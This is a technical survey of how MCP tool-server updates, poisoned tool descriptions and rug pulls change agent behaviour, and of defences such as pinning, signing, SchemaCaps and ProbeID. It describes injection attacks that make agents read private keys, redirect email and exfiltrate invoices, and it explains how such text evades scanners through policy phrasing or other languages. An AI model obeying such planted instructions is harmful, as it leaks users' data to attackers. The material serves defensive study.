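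## Updates that leave old calls valid but change what they do

Before updating a tool server, an owner who doesn't want to break other people's software usually checks whether every call that worked before will still work. Engineers call such an update backward compatible. GitHub (2026), for instance, keeps a renamed tool's old name working as an alias. Checking old calls is a good test for an ordinary program, which makes only the calls its programmer wrote. A new optional argument does nothing until somebody edits the program to use it.

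An agent's model writes each call anew from the tool definition in its prompt, so it can use a new optional argument as soon as the updated definition arrives. In MCPEvol-Bench, GPT-5.4 needlessly filled in new price limits, which only led to an empty list of trains. Needlessly filling in an argument that decides where a file goes could do more damage.

Suppose that V is the set of calls a tool's old schema accepts, and V′ the set its new schema accepts. The update is compatible if

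V ⊆ V′.

A team that approved the old tool accepted the risk of the calls in V. Its approval covers the new version only if

V′ ⊆ V.

Both conditions hold only when the two sets are equal. So any compatible change to the set of accepted calls gives the agent options that the team never considered. Most of these options are trivial, such as a choice of sort order. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), a paper due at a conference in February 2027, calls an argument "authority-bearing" if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. Page numbers, search filters and the text of a message don't count.

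### A new choice of shell

Desktop Commander is a tool server that lets an agent run commands and work with files on the user's computer. Ameur and colleagues use one of its updates as their main example:

```text
0.1.34   execute_command(command, timeout_ms)
0.1.35   execute_command(command, timeout_ms, shell)
```

The older version rejected any argument other than the command and the time limit. The newer one also lets the agent name the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call to the tool is still valid.

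Suppose a team lets its agent list files on a Windows machine and do nothing else. The server runs commands in Command Prompt, the older Windows shell. The team's rule accepts only commands that begin with `dir`, and it rejects the characters that Command Prompt uses to chain commands or redirect their output. The agent then sends this:

```text
dir; Remove-Item orders.csv
```

The rule lets it through, which does no harm under version 0.1.34 because Command Prompt treats the semicolon as a space, looks for files with those two names and deletes nothing. PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, treats the semicolon as a separator between commands, so it lists the folder and then deletes `orders.csv`. Under version 0.1.35 the agent can choose PowerShell in the call itself. The team's unchanged rule still checks every command, but it no longer limits what can run. The schema accepts any text as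 the name of the shell, so it doesn't restrict the agent to a known list.

Desktop Commander's release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present the new argument as a convenience for people who switch between shells. The same release started blocking some dangerous commands by default, which improved security. But it also moved the lists of blocked commands and permitted folders into a shared configuration that a tool call can change. The maintainers advised users to make such changes in a separate chat from their main work.

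Many users probably received these changes without choosing to. With either of two supported installation methods, Desktop Commander updated itself whenever the user restarted Claude, according to its installation guide.

### Comparing 604 releases

To find out whether other servers make similar changes, Ameur and colleagues collected releases published between January 2025 and September 2026. They took the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that would list their tools without real credentials. They sampled at most 20 releases of each package and got 604 releases of 39 packages to run. They then compared the tools in each release with those in the next one sampled, and counted each tool whose input schema differed as one change.

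| | Official servers | Third-party servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases compared | 337 | 228 | 565 |
| Schema changes | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| Compatible changes | 63 | 517 | 580 |
| Compatible changes that widened something | 34 | 378 | 412 |

About 71% of the compatible changes gave the agent new options. Most of the rest changed how the schema was written but not which calls it accepted.

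The commonest widening, in 167 cases, was a new argument on a tool that had previously rejected anything unlisted, as in Desktop Commander. In 134 cases an existing argument began to accept more values. In another 129, a tool or part of its input began to accept arguments that the schema doesn't list at all, which makes it impossible to write a rule for each of them by name. (Some changes belong to more than one of these groups.)

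The figure of 412 includes harmless widenings. To find the serious ones, the researchers first flagged arguments whose names suggested authority. This gave 84 changes. Two researchers then judged the arguments separately, and the third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and found ten more whose argument names had not suggested authority, for a total of 76, or 13% of the compatible changes. The true number may be higher, because they looked for missed cases only among newly added arguments.

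Some of the manually verified examples would matter to almost any business. Firecrawl, a service that collects web pages, added an argument for a web address that receives data. A GitLab tool added one that selects the target project. A tool for Sentry, which tracks software errors, began letting the agent choose the address of the regional server it contacts.

All 84 changes flagged as serious came from six third-party servers. A server for automating mobile phones accounted for 42 of them, mostly because it added the same two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. An error-tracking server accounted for 20, and the other four servers for 22. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their sample of packages, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%.

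Ameur and colleagues state that the comparison shows such changes exist and "does not estimate an ecosystem rate". It covers popular servers that users run themselves and leaves out hosted ones like the shop's order server. An average would also be of little use to a team because the changes are concentrated. Most of the team's servers may never add an argument of this kind, but a single release of one server may add them to dozens of tools.

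The counts also don't measure how often agents use the options that a wider schema gives them. In their demonstration, the researchers used a scripted program that followed any planted instruction, instead of a language model. But they found no client that asks its user to approve a tool again when the tool's schema widens, so usually nothing would stop an agent from using the new option.

Another 807 changes in the same releases affected only a tool's description or title, which a schema compatibility check does not cover. The vendor's instruction for the shop's agent to ask for a start date would have been one of these changes.

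### The same call with a different result

An update can also change what an existing call does. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent identical calls to neighbouring versions of several servers and recorded the operations each version attempted. They used local stand-ins, so the calls created nothing on GitHub or Azure.

One call asked GitHub's server to create a repository, a store for code and its history, and gave only a name:

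```json
{
  "name": "create_repository",
  "arguments": { "name": "project-x" }
}
```

The `create_repository` tool has an optional argument called `private`. When a call left it out, version 1.3.0 tried to create a public repository, but version 1.4.0, published in June 2026, tried to create a private one. SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, explained that under the old default, agents could publish source code and configuration files by accident.

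Kim and Kang found the same pattern elsewhere:

| Server | Call | Older version | Newer version | Definition changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Create a repository, visibility omitted | Public | Private | Yes |
| Azure | Create a Redis database, network setting omitted | Open to public networks | Closed to public networks | Yes |
| Reference Git server | Compare code, with a target that Git reads as an option | Writes a file | Rejects the call | No |
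| DBHub | Change a database in read-only mode | Changes it | Rejects the call | No |

Microsoft's Azure server always switched on public network access in test release 2.0.0-beta.31. The next release, beta.32, added a setting for public network access, with access off by default.

The Git case is a repaired security fault. The tool shows the differences between two versions of some code, and one argument specifies what to compare with. Git treats text that starts with a dash as an option, and one such option writes the output to a file. The older server passed the argument to Git unchecked, so a call meant only to display differences could overwrite a file. The newer server rejects such calls. The definition of this tool is the same in both versions of the server, as is the relevant part of DBHub's definition, so comparing definitions would not have revealed either repair.

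A comparison would have caught the GitHub change, because the new definition states the default. Such changes may be rare, since Ameur and colleagues found a changed default in only one of their 580 compatible changes. But their method detects a default only if the schema declares it, and many defaults exist only in the server's code. Kim and Kang selected releases in which they knew something important had changed, so their cases don't show how common the problem is either.

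### How a call reaches a version it wasn't written for

Such updates matter mainly because a call can run on a different version from the one whose definition the model read. An ordinary call contains only the tool's name and arguments. It doesn't identify the description the model read or the version of the server that supplied it.

Suppose a company runs GitHub's server itself, and an employee asks the agent to create a private repository. The model reads in version 1.4.0's definition that repositories are private by default, so it leaves out the argument that sets visibility. The application holds the call until a manager approves it. Before that happens, an engineer finds an unrelated fault in 1.4.0 and reverts to 1.3.0. An hour later the manager sees exactly the arguments the model wrote, which contain no error, and approves the call. The older server then creates a public repository.

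Kim and Kang reproduced this sequence with four copies of the server. After they replaced all four with the older version, every waiting call tried to create a public repository. In a second test they ran two old copies beside two new ones, as companies often do during a gradual update, and spread the requests among them at random. Whenever the model had read the new definition and its call reached an old copy, the result was again a public repository. If half the copies are old and each request is equally likely to reach any of them, this happens to a quarter of such calls:

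½ × ½ = ¼.

MCP's July revision probably makes such mixtures easier to produce, because requests no longer belong to a session and can go to different copies of a server. Sending all of a client's requests to the same copy prevented the mismatch in Kim and Kang's test.

The researchers also tested the reverse case, using an invented tool whose new version was the dangerous one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a call that left out the recipient, so the call would go to the default recipient, which was safe at the time. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and notified the client that its tools had changed. The application left the call as it was. All 12 calls that the researchers held back in this way went to the new recipient.

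Setting important options explicitly sometimes helps. If a call sets `private` to true, both versions of GitHub's server try to create a private repository. Being explicit might not have helped with Azure, because the older version always turned on public access and had no setting for it.

These experiments show that the failure is possible, but the researchers arranged the timing. If a call runs a second after the model writes it, an update will hardly ever take effect in between. The risk is greater where approvals take hours or an update takes days to reach every copy. In all four real cases the newer version was the safer one, so a mismatch there is dangerous only if the call reaches an older version than the one the model read about.

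### Different answers from the same version

Keeping a server on one version would stop most of the changes described so far, but the data it returns can still change. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 16 servers and 59 tools in their eleven-week study. They recorded each tool's answers to a set of requests, then sent the same requests eleven more times over that period. They called only tools that read data, on servers that need no access key. At the start, they sent each request three times to measure how much the answers normally varied, and they ignored details such as timestamps.

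Differences from the original answers were scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although all the recorded server versions stayed the same.

| Tools | Difference from the original answers | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | 1.00 for current conditions, 0.48–0.71 for the forecast, 0.23–0.29 for air quality | New weather data |
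| AWS documentation recommender | 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days, 1.00 from day 55 | The service behind the server |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80 | A different version of a library |

Three of the seven tools report the weather, so changes in their answers over eleven weeks are hardly a problem. The AWS recommender is a better example of behaviour drift. The server passes a request to Amazon's documentation service and returns the pages that the service suggests. The server's version number covers its own program but not the service, which can revise its suggestions at any time. By day 55 the recommender's answers differed from the originals by the most the scale allows, while two other tools on the same server still gave their original answers. Chen and colleagues traced the change to the service but couldn't find out why it had happened.

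The last three tools changed for a different reason. Chen and colleagues had to reinstall some of the servers during the study, and chose the same versions as before. But the servers share a toolkit that relies on a separate library to check whether a call's arguments are valid, and the toolkit accepts any release of that library across two major versions. After the reinstallation, the error messages had a different form. This matters because a model reads error messages to work out how to correct a call.

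An eighth tool changed because the researchers renamed something on their own computer, and they left it out of the count. After the rename, a file server began to list a second folder it was allowed to use. No outside company had done anything, and the server's version, start-up command and recorded settings had not changed.

Seven out of 59 isn't a reliable rate for tools in general. The researchers chose servers partly for their publishers' reputation and their download numbers, and a business would use many tools that need a login. The count could also be too low for the tools tested. Eighteen of them returned nothing but errors from the start, so the study would have missed any change in their successful answers. It also avoided tools that write data, so it couldn't have detected a change like GitHub's new default.

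### When the new version is safer

A team that responded to these cases by never updating would keep a GitHub server that publishes code when an argument is missing, a Git server that can overwrite files, and a read-only mode in DBHub that lets some changes through. Automatic updates deliver fixes for such faults quickly. Azure's *CHANGELOG* (2025) announced that the server updated itself by default and that new releases came out twice a week.

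Even a safer update can cause problems for a team that doesn't know about it. Suppose a company's agent publishes documentation by creating a repository for each new product, and the company's instructions rely on the old default. After the update, the agent still creates the repositories and reports success, but customers can't open them. The company tested the call under the old version, but nobody has repeated those tests, and the call looks the same in the company's records.

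A team loses the same control whether an update brings a new freedom, as in Desktop Commander, or removes a dangerous default, because somebody outside the team decides when its earlier tests and rules stop being accurate. A team that runs its own server can postpone the update, but users of GitHub's hosted server couldn't, because GitHub (2025) switched it to the merged pull-request tools at the same time as the local version.

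## Deliberately harmful descriptions and updates

A server owner can deliberately harm a team through the same channel used to clarify a description or fix a fault. Suppose the furniture shop's vendor had replaced its sentence about start dates with an instruction for the model to copy other customers' addresses into every search. The protocol would not have marked the new sentence as hostile.

Tool poisoning is the hiding of instructions to the model in a tool's definition. A rug pull is a harmful change to a trusted tool. The two often occur together, but a definition can contain hidden instructions from the start, and an owner can carry out a rug pull by changing only the server's code. The text of a definition doesn't always reveal the intent behind it. The same instruction to include the customer's postcode in each search might come from a vendor that uses it to improve the results or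 from one that collects postcodes to sell.

### An adding tool that read private keys

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* described both attacks on 1 April 2025. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who wrote it, connected the code editor Cursor to their own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read a settings file and a private login key on the user's computer, then pass their contents to the tool in an extra text argument. The model was also instructed to talk about arithmetic and not mention the files. Cursor's agent followed the instructions.

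The user had to approve the call, but Cursor's dialog showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the key, so the call looked like simple addition to the user.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a trusted server that could send email. The addition tool's description contained false instructions for using the email tool. The agent sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had specified a different recipient, and it never needed to call the addition tool. In the interaction log, the changed address appeared only among the arguments of the email call.

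Both experiments show that the attack was possible in one popular application in early 2025. Invariant Labs, which sold security tools for agents, didn't measure how often the attack succeeded. Willison discussed the disclosure about a week later and explained the underlying weakness, which is that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

### The unpaid invoices

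On 30 June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described how the attack could work in a business. A finance team builds an agent that answers questions about suppliers' invoices. The agent can look up approved suppliers, use the team's email and check bank details through an outside company's server. The team's lead approves that server for production without a separate security review.

Later, a developer updates the server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the developer adds an instruction to the description for the model to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary whenever it checks a supplier, supposedly to detect fraud. An analyst then asks a routine question and gets a normal answer, while the server records the invoice summary for the attacker. The agent had permission for every step, so the default settings may not trigger an alert.

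Microsoft doesn't say whether the tool's input schema also changed. The agent sends the summary in an additional argument. Changing the description would have been enough if the tool accepted any argument. If it rejected unlisted arguments, the developer would have had to expand the schema, as Desktop Commander's maintainers did with their choice of shell, and anyone comparing schemas could have seen the change.

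Microsoft says attackers used these techniques in 2026 against agents at a growing range of companies. It doesn't name any affected organisation or give a count, so outsiders can't check the claim. The finance team example appears to be hypothetical, and the article recommends several of Microsoft's own security products.

### How often models follow the instructions

Shaikh and Montaruli (July 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attacks in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They ran each combination of model and attack once in each of 11 frameworks for building agents and once through OpenAI's plain interface, for a total of 9,720 runs. In each run, a user made a harmless request to an agent connected to two servers. A legitimate server offered tools for handling files and contacting web addresses, and a malicious one supplied the poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in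 a file and set up a web server to act as the attacker's.

They counted an attack as successful if the agent contacted the attacker's address, or if it made a tool call that contained that address or the secret or that read the planted file. A few successes were calls to forbidden tools. Leaving out errors and skipped runs, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks succeeded, or 22.9%. The rate varied enormously between models:

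| Model | Runs counted | Attacks that succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 465 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 530 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 527 | 10 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 534 | 19 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 354 | 44 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 530 | 77 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 527 | 114 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 533 | 233 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 529 | 233 | 44.0% |
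| Llama 4 Maverick | 533 | 235 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 493 | 245 | 49.7% |

The 26 attacks that the researchers classed as direct tool poisoning succeeded 27.2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the other attacks. The study included no Gemini model, and the rates may differ for models released since July.

The choice of framework mattered much less. Eight frameworks and the plain interface had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 11 frameworks checked the content of tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it will not load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the attacks reused a legitimate tool's name. In five other frameworks, the researchers' own code resolved name clashes by keeping the malicious tool, which may have raised their rates.

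The secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those counted, but that figure is probably too low as a measure of harm. In another 1,067 runs, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but sent nothing on. A real attacker could have kept whatever the call contained. In 290 more runs, the agent read the planted file but nothing left the computer.

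A low rate can also have causes other than good judgement. The AG2 framework scored 4.6% because it rarely completed the calls that send data out, although the models still requested them. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test whether the agents could do their ordinary work without an attack, so a model that was poor at using tools would look safe. Claude Opus 4.8's result is easier to interpret because it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 called the text a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

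Even 1.5% could matter to a company whose agent holds thousands of conversations a day, since the poisoned text would be in all of them. But the chances don't simply add up across conversations. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result, which suggests that a given text mostly either works on a given agent or doesn't. An attacker could keep rewriting the text until it worked, whereas the study used a fixed set of attacks based largely on published techniques, some of which may have been in the models' training data.

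Earlier studies reported higher rates. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark that tested 20 agent set-ups on 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, but this included calls that models wrote but that never ran. More capable models were often easier to exploit. That pattern has since reversed for Anthropic's models, the newest of which were the most resistant, but Mistral Large 3 followed poisoned instructions twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

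### The copied emails

In the best-documented real case, an npm package called `postmark-mcp` stole users' email without using a poisoned description. The package, which a developer published in September 2025, let agents send email through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. Postmark has confirmed that the theft happened and that it had no part in the package.

The security company Koi found that the developer had copied Postmark's genuine code and published 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists 1.0.16 as the version that introduced the malicious code.

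Koi portrays the package as a tool that developers had come to rely on every day, but they had little time to do so. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. The fifteen version numbers took two days, so they are not evidence of a long record.

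The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, a figure it calls a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The package was less than two weeks old when its removal became news, so the weekly figure can't reflect much history, and it also counts automated installations.

Only the server's code changed. The model called a tool to send an email, and the server added the hidden recipient afterwards, so using Claude Fable 5 would have been no safer than using Amazon Nova Pro. In maintenance terms, this was behaviour drift, and comparing tool definitions would not have detected it. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but copies already installed kept forwarding email.

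### A server that waited for three calls

Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, reports an August 2026 campaign in which attackers spread a malicious server through pull requests to public GitHub projects. The server offered to format and summarise text. After a client made three tool calls, the server changed the instructions it returned, telling the agent to look for login keys, Amazon cloud credentials and the user's command history.

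The delay probably helped it pass inspection, since anyone who connected and only read the tool list would have seen harmless text. The server's program may well have contained the switch from the start, in which case even users who never installed an update would have received the second set of instructions. How soon they received it would depend on the client. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested fetch the tool list at most once per session, so if the new instructions were in that list, agents built on them would have received the instructions only in a later session.

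Fogel's report establishes that somebody was distributing such a server in the summer of 2026, but this alone does not show whether agents obeyed it, or how many did.

Other evidence is thinner. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites community reports of poisoned descriptions in Smithery and another catalogue, Glama. It also cites a security flaw in `mcp-remote`, a program used by MCP clients. A malicious server could use the flaw to bypass the model and run commands on the user's computer by supplying a specially written web address during login.

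No attacker in these cases gained access by moving a trusted server to a new host, although the moves in Kraishan's census show that opportunities to do so exist.

### A search that found no poisoned tools

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the official registry and found no poisoned descriptions. When a search of *n* servers finds nothing, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval used in the census is

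z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For 14,353 servers the limit is 0.027%, or about four servers. But the scanner could check for poisoning only in the 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories from which it had extracted tool definitions. With those repositories as the sample, the limit rises to about 0.09%. That is still low, so crude poisoning is unlikely to be widespread in the registry.

The scanner looked for four kinds of wording: orders to override earlier instructions, orders to conceal something from the user, orders to read credential files, and the emphatic tags that appear in published attacks. It would probably have caught the descriptions that Invariant Labs wrote. An attacker who knows these patterns can avoid them by presenting the instruction as a company policy or writing it in another language.

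Shaikh and Montaruli tested their own scanner, which used different patterns, and it rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks. The attacks it missed included policy statements, instructions in other languages, invisible characters and text outside the description. A disguise that gets past a scanner may also fail to influence the model. The invisible characters never worked in 209 runs, but instructions in Chinese or German that claimed official authority succeeded 66% of the time. Broader patterns would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. The scanner already flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they recommended another tool on the same server.

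Nobody knows how many poisoned descriptions Kraishan's scanner would miss. A manual check of 120 files that it had passed found two problems it had missed, both in the handling of login tokens, but a sample that small is unlikely to include something as rare as poisoning. The scan also read public source code, and a hosted server may run different code. The scanner would have found no poisoned text in `postmark-mcp`, because that package's description was accurate except that it omitted the extra recipient.

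A rate among listed servers is an even poorer guide to targeted attacks. It gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server that handles a thousand companies' invoices, and the median server in the census had one star on GitHub. An attacker who wanted the finance team's invoices would need to control only the outside server that the team used. Since a server may offer different tools to callers with different permissions, its owner could show the poisoned description to that customer alone. The Deadbugz attackers also approached projects directly through pull requests, which a search of the registry wouldn't detect.

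The experiments show that agents can follow hostile text in a tool's definition, and the `postmark-mcp` case shows that somebody has used an update to steal. Neither tells the shop how likely its own vendor's server is to become malicious. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many agents in use have encountered such attacks, including attacks that nobody noticed. The analyst in Microsoft's example, for instance, would not have noticed anything to report.

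## What freezing, checking and probing tools can prevent

The furniture shop can't stop its vendor from rewriting `search_orders`, but it can put safeguards in place before its agent uses the new version. It can keep the old description in its own code, require somebody to approve changes, or send the tool test requests and compare the answers. Each safeguard misses some changes and takes work that the shop had hoped to leave to the vendor.

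### Keeping a copy of the definitions

Vendoring means copying outside material into a developer's own code, so that it changes only when the developer edits it. Vercel's `mcp-to-ai-sdk` does this by downloading a server's tool list and writing the definitions into files. Developers then import only the tools they want. They can rewrite a description to suit their model or restrict the values an argument can take, and later edits go through the same review as the rest of their code.

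If the shop had made its copy before the vendor's edit, its prompt would never have contained the instruction to ask for a start date. A malicious owner also couldn't poison the description or give the agent a new delete function.

But the copy covers only the text. The last lines of each generated file send the call to the original server under the tool's original name. The server runs whatever code its owner has installed that day, so the frozen description can become false. Vercel warns developers to treat the responses as untrusted, since a tool's result can also carry instructions to the model.

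### A renamed argument

Suppose the vendor tidies up its naming and changes `start_date` to `from_date`. The shop's copy still has the old name. A hotel that orders furniture every week asks about a sofa it bought in March, and the model writes a call that fits the copy exactly:

```json
{
  "name": "search_orders",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "C-2291",
    "start_date": "2026-03-01"
  }
}
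```

If the vendor's server rejects arguments it doesn't recognise, the agent receives an error. The error message may include `from_date`, but the shop's copy doesn't list that argument, so an application that checks calls against the copy would block the corrected call. Searches by date stay broken until a developer updates the file, although the errors show that something is wrong.

If the server ignores unknown arguments, the call succeeds. The server treats it as a search without a start date and returns the hotel's ten most recent orders, which don't include the sofa. The agent then tells the hotel that there is no such order. An agent with the live definition would have used the argument's new name and found the order.

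A copy can also go out of date even if the arguments stay the same. A definition of GitHub's `create_repository` copied before version 1.4.0 lacks the note that new repositories are private by default. An agent asked for a public repository might leave out the setting and create a private one.

The shop can reduce this risk by comparing its copy with the live list, perhaps once an hour, and alerting a developer when they differ. This check doesn't require giving the live list to the model.

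### Pinning by checksum

Checksums make it easy to detect changes to a tool's definition. After someone reviews the definition, the application stores its checksum. The application recomputes the checksum each time the client fetches the tool list, and if the result differs, it can block the tool or raise an alert.

In 2026, Vercel added functions to its toolkit that use checksums to detect changes to tools. According to a code comment reproduced by the software security company Socket, the checksum covers a tool's description, input schema and title. It doesn't cover the output schema or the annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. The application's developers have to store the approved values and decide how to respond to a change. A checksum shows only that something changed, so a team that wants to see what changed also needs to keep the approved text.

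A team that runs a server itself can pin the whole software package. Pinning any of the first 15 versions of `postmark-mcp` would have protected users, because the code that stole email came in a later version. A team can't see the code of a hosted server, but it can record the server's address. Kraishan recommends that clients store the host and the package checksum the first time they use a server and tell the user if either changes. A move to a new host should require the user's consent again.

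Pinning protects users only if the version they first install is safe. Someone who first installed `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.16 would have pinned a version that already stole data. Pinning a package also doesn't necessarily pin the libraries it depends on. In Chen and colleagues' eleven-week study, reinstalled servers returned different error messages because their libraries had changed.

Strict pinning can also stop harmless work. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were waiting when the server's version changed. Three would still have produced a private result and three a public one. Exact pinning stopped all six, while approving the whole release let all six through. Kim and Kang's system worked out what each call would do on the other version, completed the three safe calls and blocked the rest. It needs a trusted gateway and a reviewed analysis of the server's source code, so the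 shop couldn't use it with a vendor's hosted server.

### Signed and versioned definitions

A checksum doesn't show who wrote a definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that server owners sign their definitions. The owner signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The signature covers the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature with the public key, then compares the definition with the one the user last approved. It asks the user to approve the definition again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number.

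Signature checks might have helped users who thought that `postmark-mcp` came from Postmark, because the developer couldn't have signed it with Postmark's key. But a genuine owner can sign a harmful update, and the user then has to recognise the harm in an approval request.

Signing offers even less protection when only the server's code changes. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the owner of a wallpaper tool secretly changes it to upload financial documents but leaves its version at 1.0. The signed definition would still match. The researchers suggest adding a checksum of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the interface behind it, so that changing the contract would require a new version. That should reveal documented changes to an API, but the tool's owner has no reason to document the upload. Their proposal also includes a separate program that checks each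 action against a policy. This program could block the upload if the tool can reach files only through it.

Owners have to protect their keys, clients have to verify signatures and explain new versions to users, and neither benefits much until the other takes part. Bhatt and colleagues published a demonstration, but they argue from the design and don't measure how many attacks it stops.

### Asking only when a tool gains power

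Pinning a full definition triggers a request for approval even when the owner has only corrected a comma. Ameur and colleagues designed SchemaCaps to require approval only if a new schema could let the agent do something the old one didn't. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the client and the server. When a definition changes, it works roughly as follows:

1. If the server's start-up command or reported name has changed, suspend all its tools.
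2. If the tool no longer claims to be read-only, or newly declares that it can destroy data or reach outside systems, suspend it.
3. If the input schema is unchanged, accept the update.
4. If the old schema links arguments in ways that prevent checking them one by one, suspend the tool.
5. Otherwise, check each argument. Suspend the tool if an argument accepts new values, has become optional or has a different default. Do the same if the tool used to reject unlisted arguments and now has a new one or accepts any, or if it has lost an argument that was required or had a default.
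6. If none of this applies, accept the new schema.

The proxy hides a suspended tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, approve it with tighter limits, or reject it. The user can also mark arguments such as page numbers as harmless, but by default the proxy treats no argument as harmless.

SchemaCaps can accept an update that breaks old calls. If the vendor made `start_date` compulsory, for instance, calls without it would fail, but SchemaCaps would accept the update because it gives the agent fewer options than before.

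Because of the third step, SchemaCaps protects permissions but not the prompt. The vendor's sentence about start dates would reach the model without anyone's approval. So would a hidden instruction to copy customers' addresses into every search, as long as the input schema stayed the same.

To test the rule, the researchers replayed six real updates that had widened a schema, including one that gave Desktop Commander a new choice of shell. SchemaCaps and pinning suspended the tool all six times, while a compatibility check accepted every update. When a test server changed its behaviour but kept its schema, none of these safeguards detected the change.

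The researchers also generated 600 artificial schema changes, 330 of which gave the agent new options. The rule they first submitted for publication accepted 27 of those 330 without requesting approval. The corrected rule caught all 330, but it also requested approval for 123 (46%) of the 270 changes that added no new options. That share depends on the mix of changes the researchers generated.

### How many requests each rule makes

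Ameur and colleagues applied the rules to the 565 pairs of releases in their comparison. One request means one changed tool in one update:

| When approval is required | Requests | Per pair of releases | Per pair, third-party servers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the schema, description or title | 2,004 | 3.55 | 8.31 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 2.12 | 4.87 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
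| Changes that may break old calls | 617 | 1.09 | 2.60 |

The figures leave out 907 newly added tools, which need approval under every rule and add another 1.61 requests per pair.

SchemaCaps and the compatibility check make almost the same number of approval requests, but for different changes. The compatibility check accepts all 412 compatible changes that gave the agent new options, while SchemaCaps requires approval for each one.

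Compared with pinning everything, SchemaCaps saves 1,359 requests, or 68%. But 807 of these concern changes to a description or title only. A team that used SchemaCaps for schemas and checksums for the text would face at least

645 + 807 = 1,452 requests,

which is at best 28% fewer than under full pinning. Most of the saving therefore comes from leaving the prompt unprotected.

A team that has ten servers like the third-party ones in this sample and installs two updates of each every month could expect about 166 approval requests a month with full pinning and 53 with SchemaCaps. These averages depend heavily on a few servers. For instance, when the mobile phone server added two arguments to 37 tools, that counted as 37 requests, although a well-designed approval screen could present them as one change.

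The proxy also holds the agent's calls while SchemaCaps decides, which took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 10.5 seconds. This happens once for each changed tool, so the delay probably matters less than the time people spend on approvals.

### Comparing stored and fresh answers

A check that reads only definitions can't detect that `search_orders` has started to skip shipped orders. ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues developed alongside their eleven-week study, tests the tool's responses instead. When a team first approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 test calls from the tool's input schema. The calls try extreme values and listed options, and include or omit optional arguments. ProbeID stores the responses, leaving out details that normally change, such as timestamps.

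Later, before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID repeats a secret random selection of these calls. It measures how much each new response differs from the stored one, and refuses the tool if the average difference is too large. If several tools share a description, it chooses the one whose responses are closest to the stored ones, or none if two are about equally close.

The number of test calls matters most for changes that affect few inputs. Suppose a tool now answers a fraction *φ* of the possible test calls differently, and any difference counts as a failure. The chance that *m* random calls all miss the change is about

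(1 − *φ*)^*m*.

If a change to a tool affects one call in twenty, a check that uses 32 test calls misses it about 19% of the time, and one that uses 64 misses it about 4% of the time. When a tool's answers normally vary, the check has to allow for some difference, which makes small changes harder to catch. Chen and colleagues compared average differences over the full set of stored calls and missed a change to one input in twenty on 14 of 22 locally run tools. They later designed a stricter limit that caught more of these changes, but it also refused every legitimate update they tested that altered a tool's answers.

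The researchers then tried ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a tool-use benchmark. They replaced tools on four servers with altered versions that returned some wrong values. They found the wrong values by also sending every call to the original tool and comparing the answers.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received wrong data | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
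| Calls that returned wrong data | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) |
| Calls refused | None | 102 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

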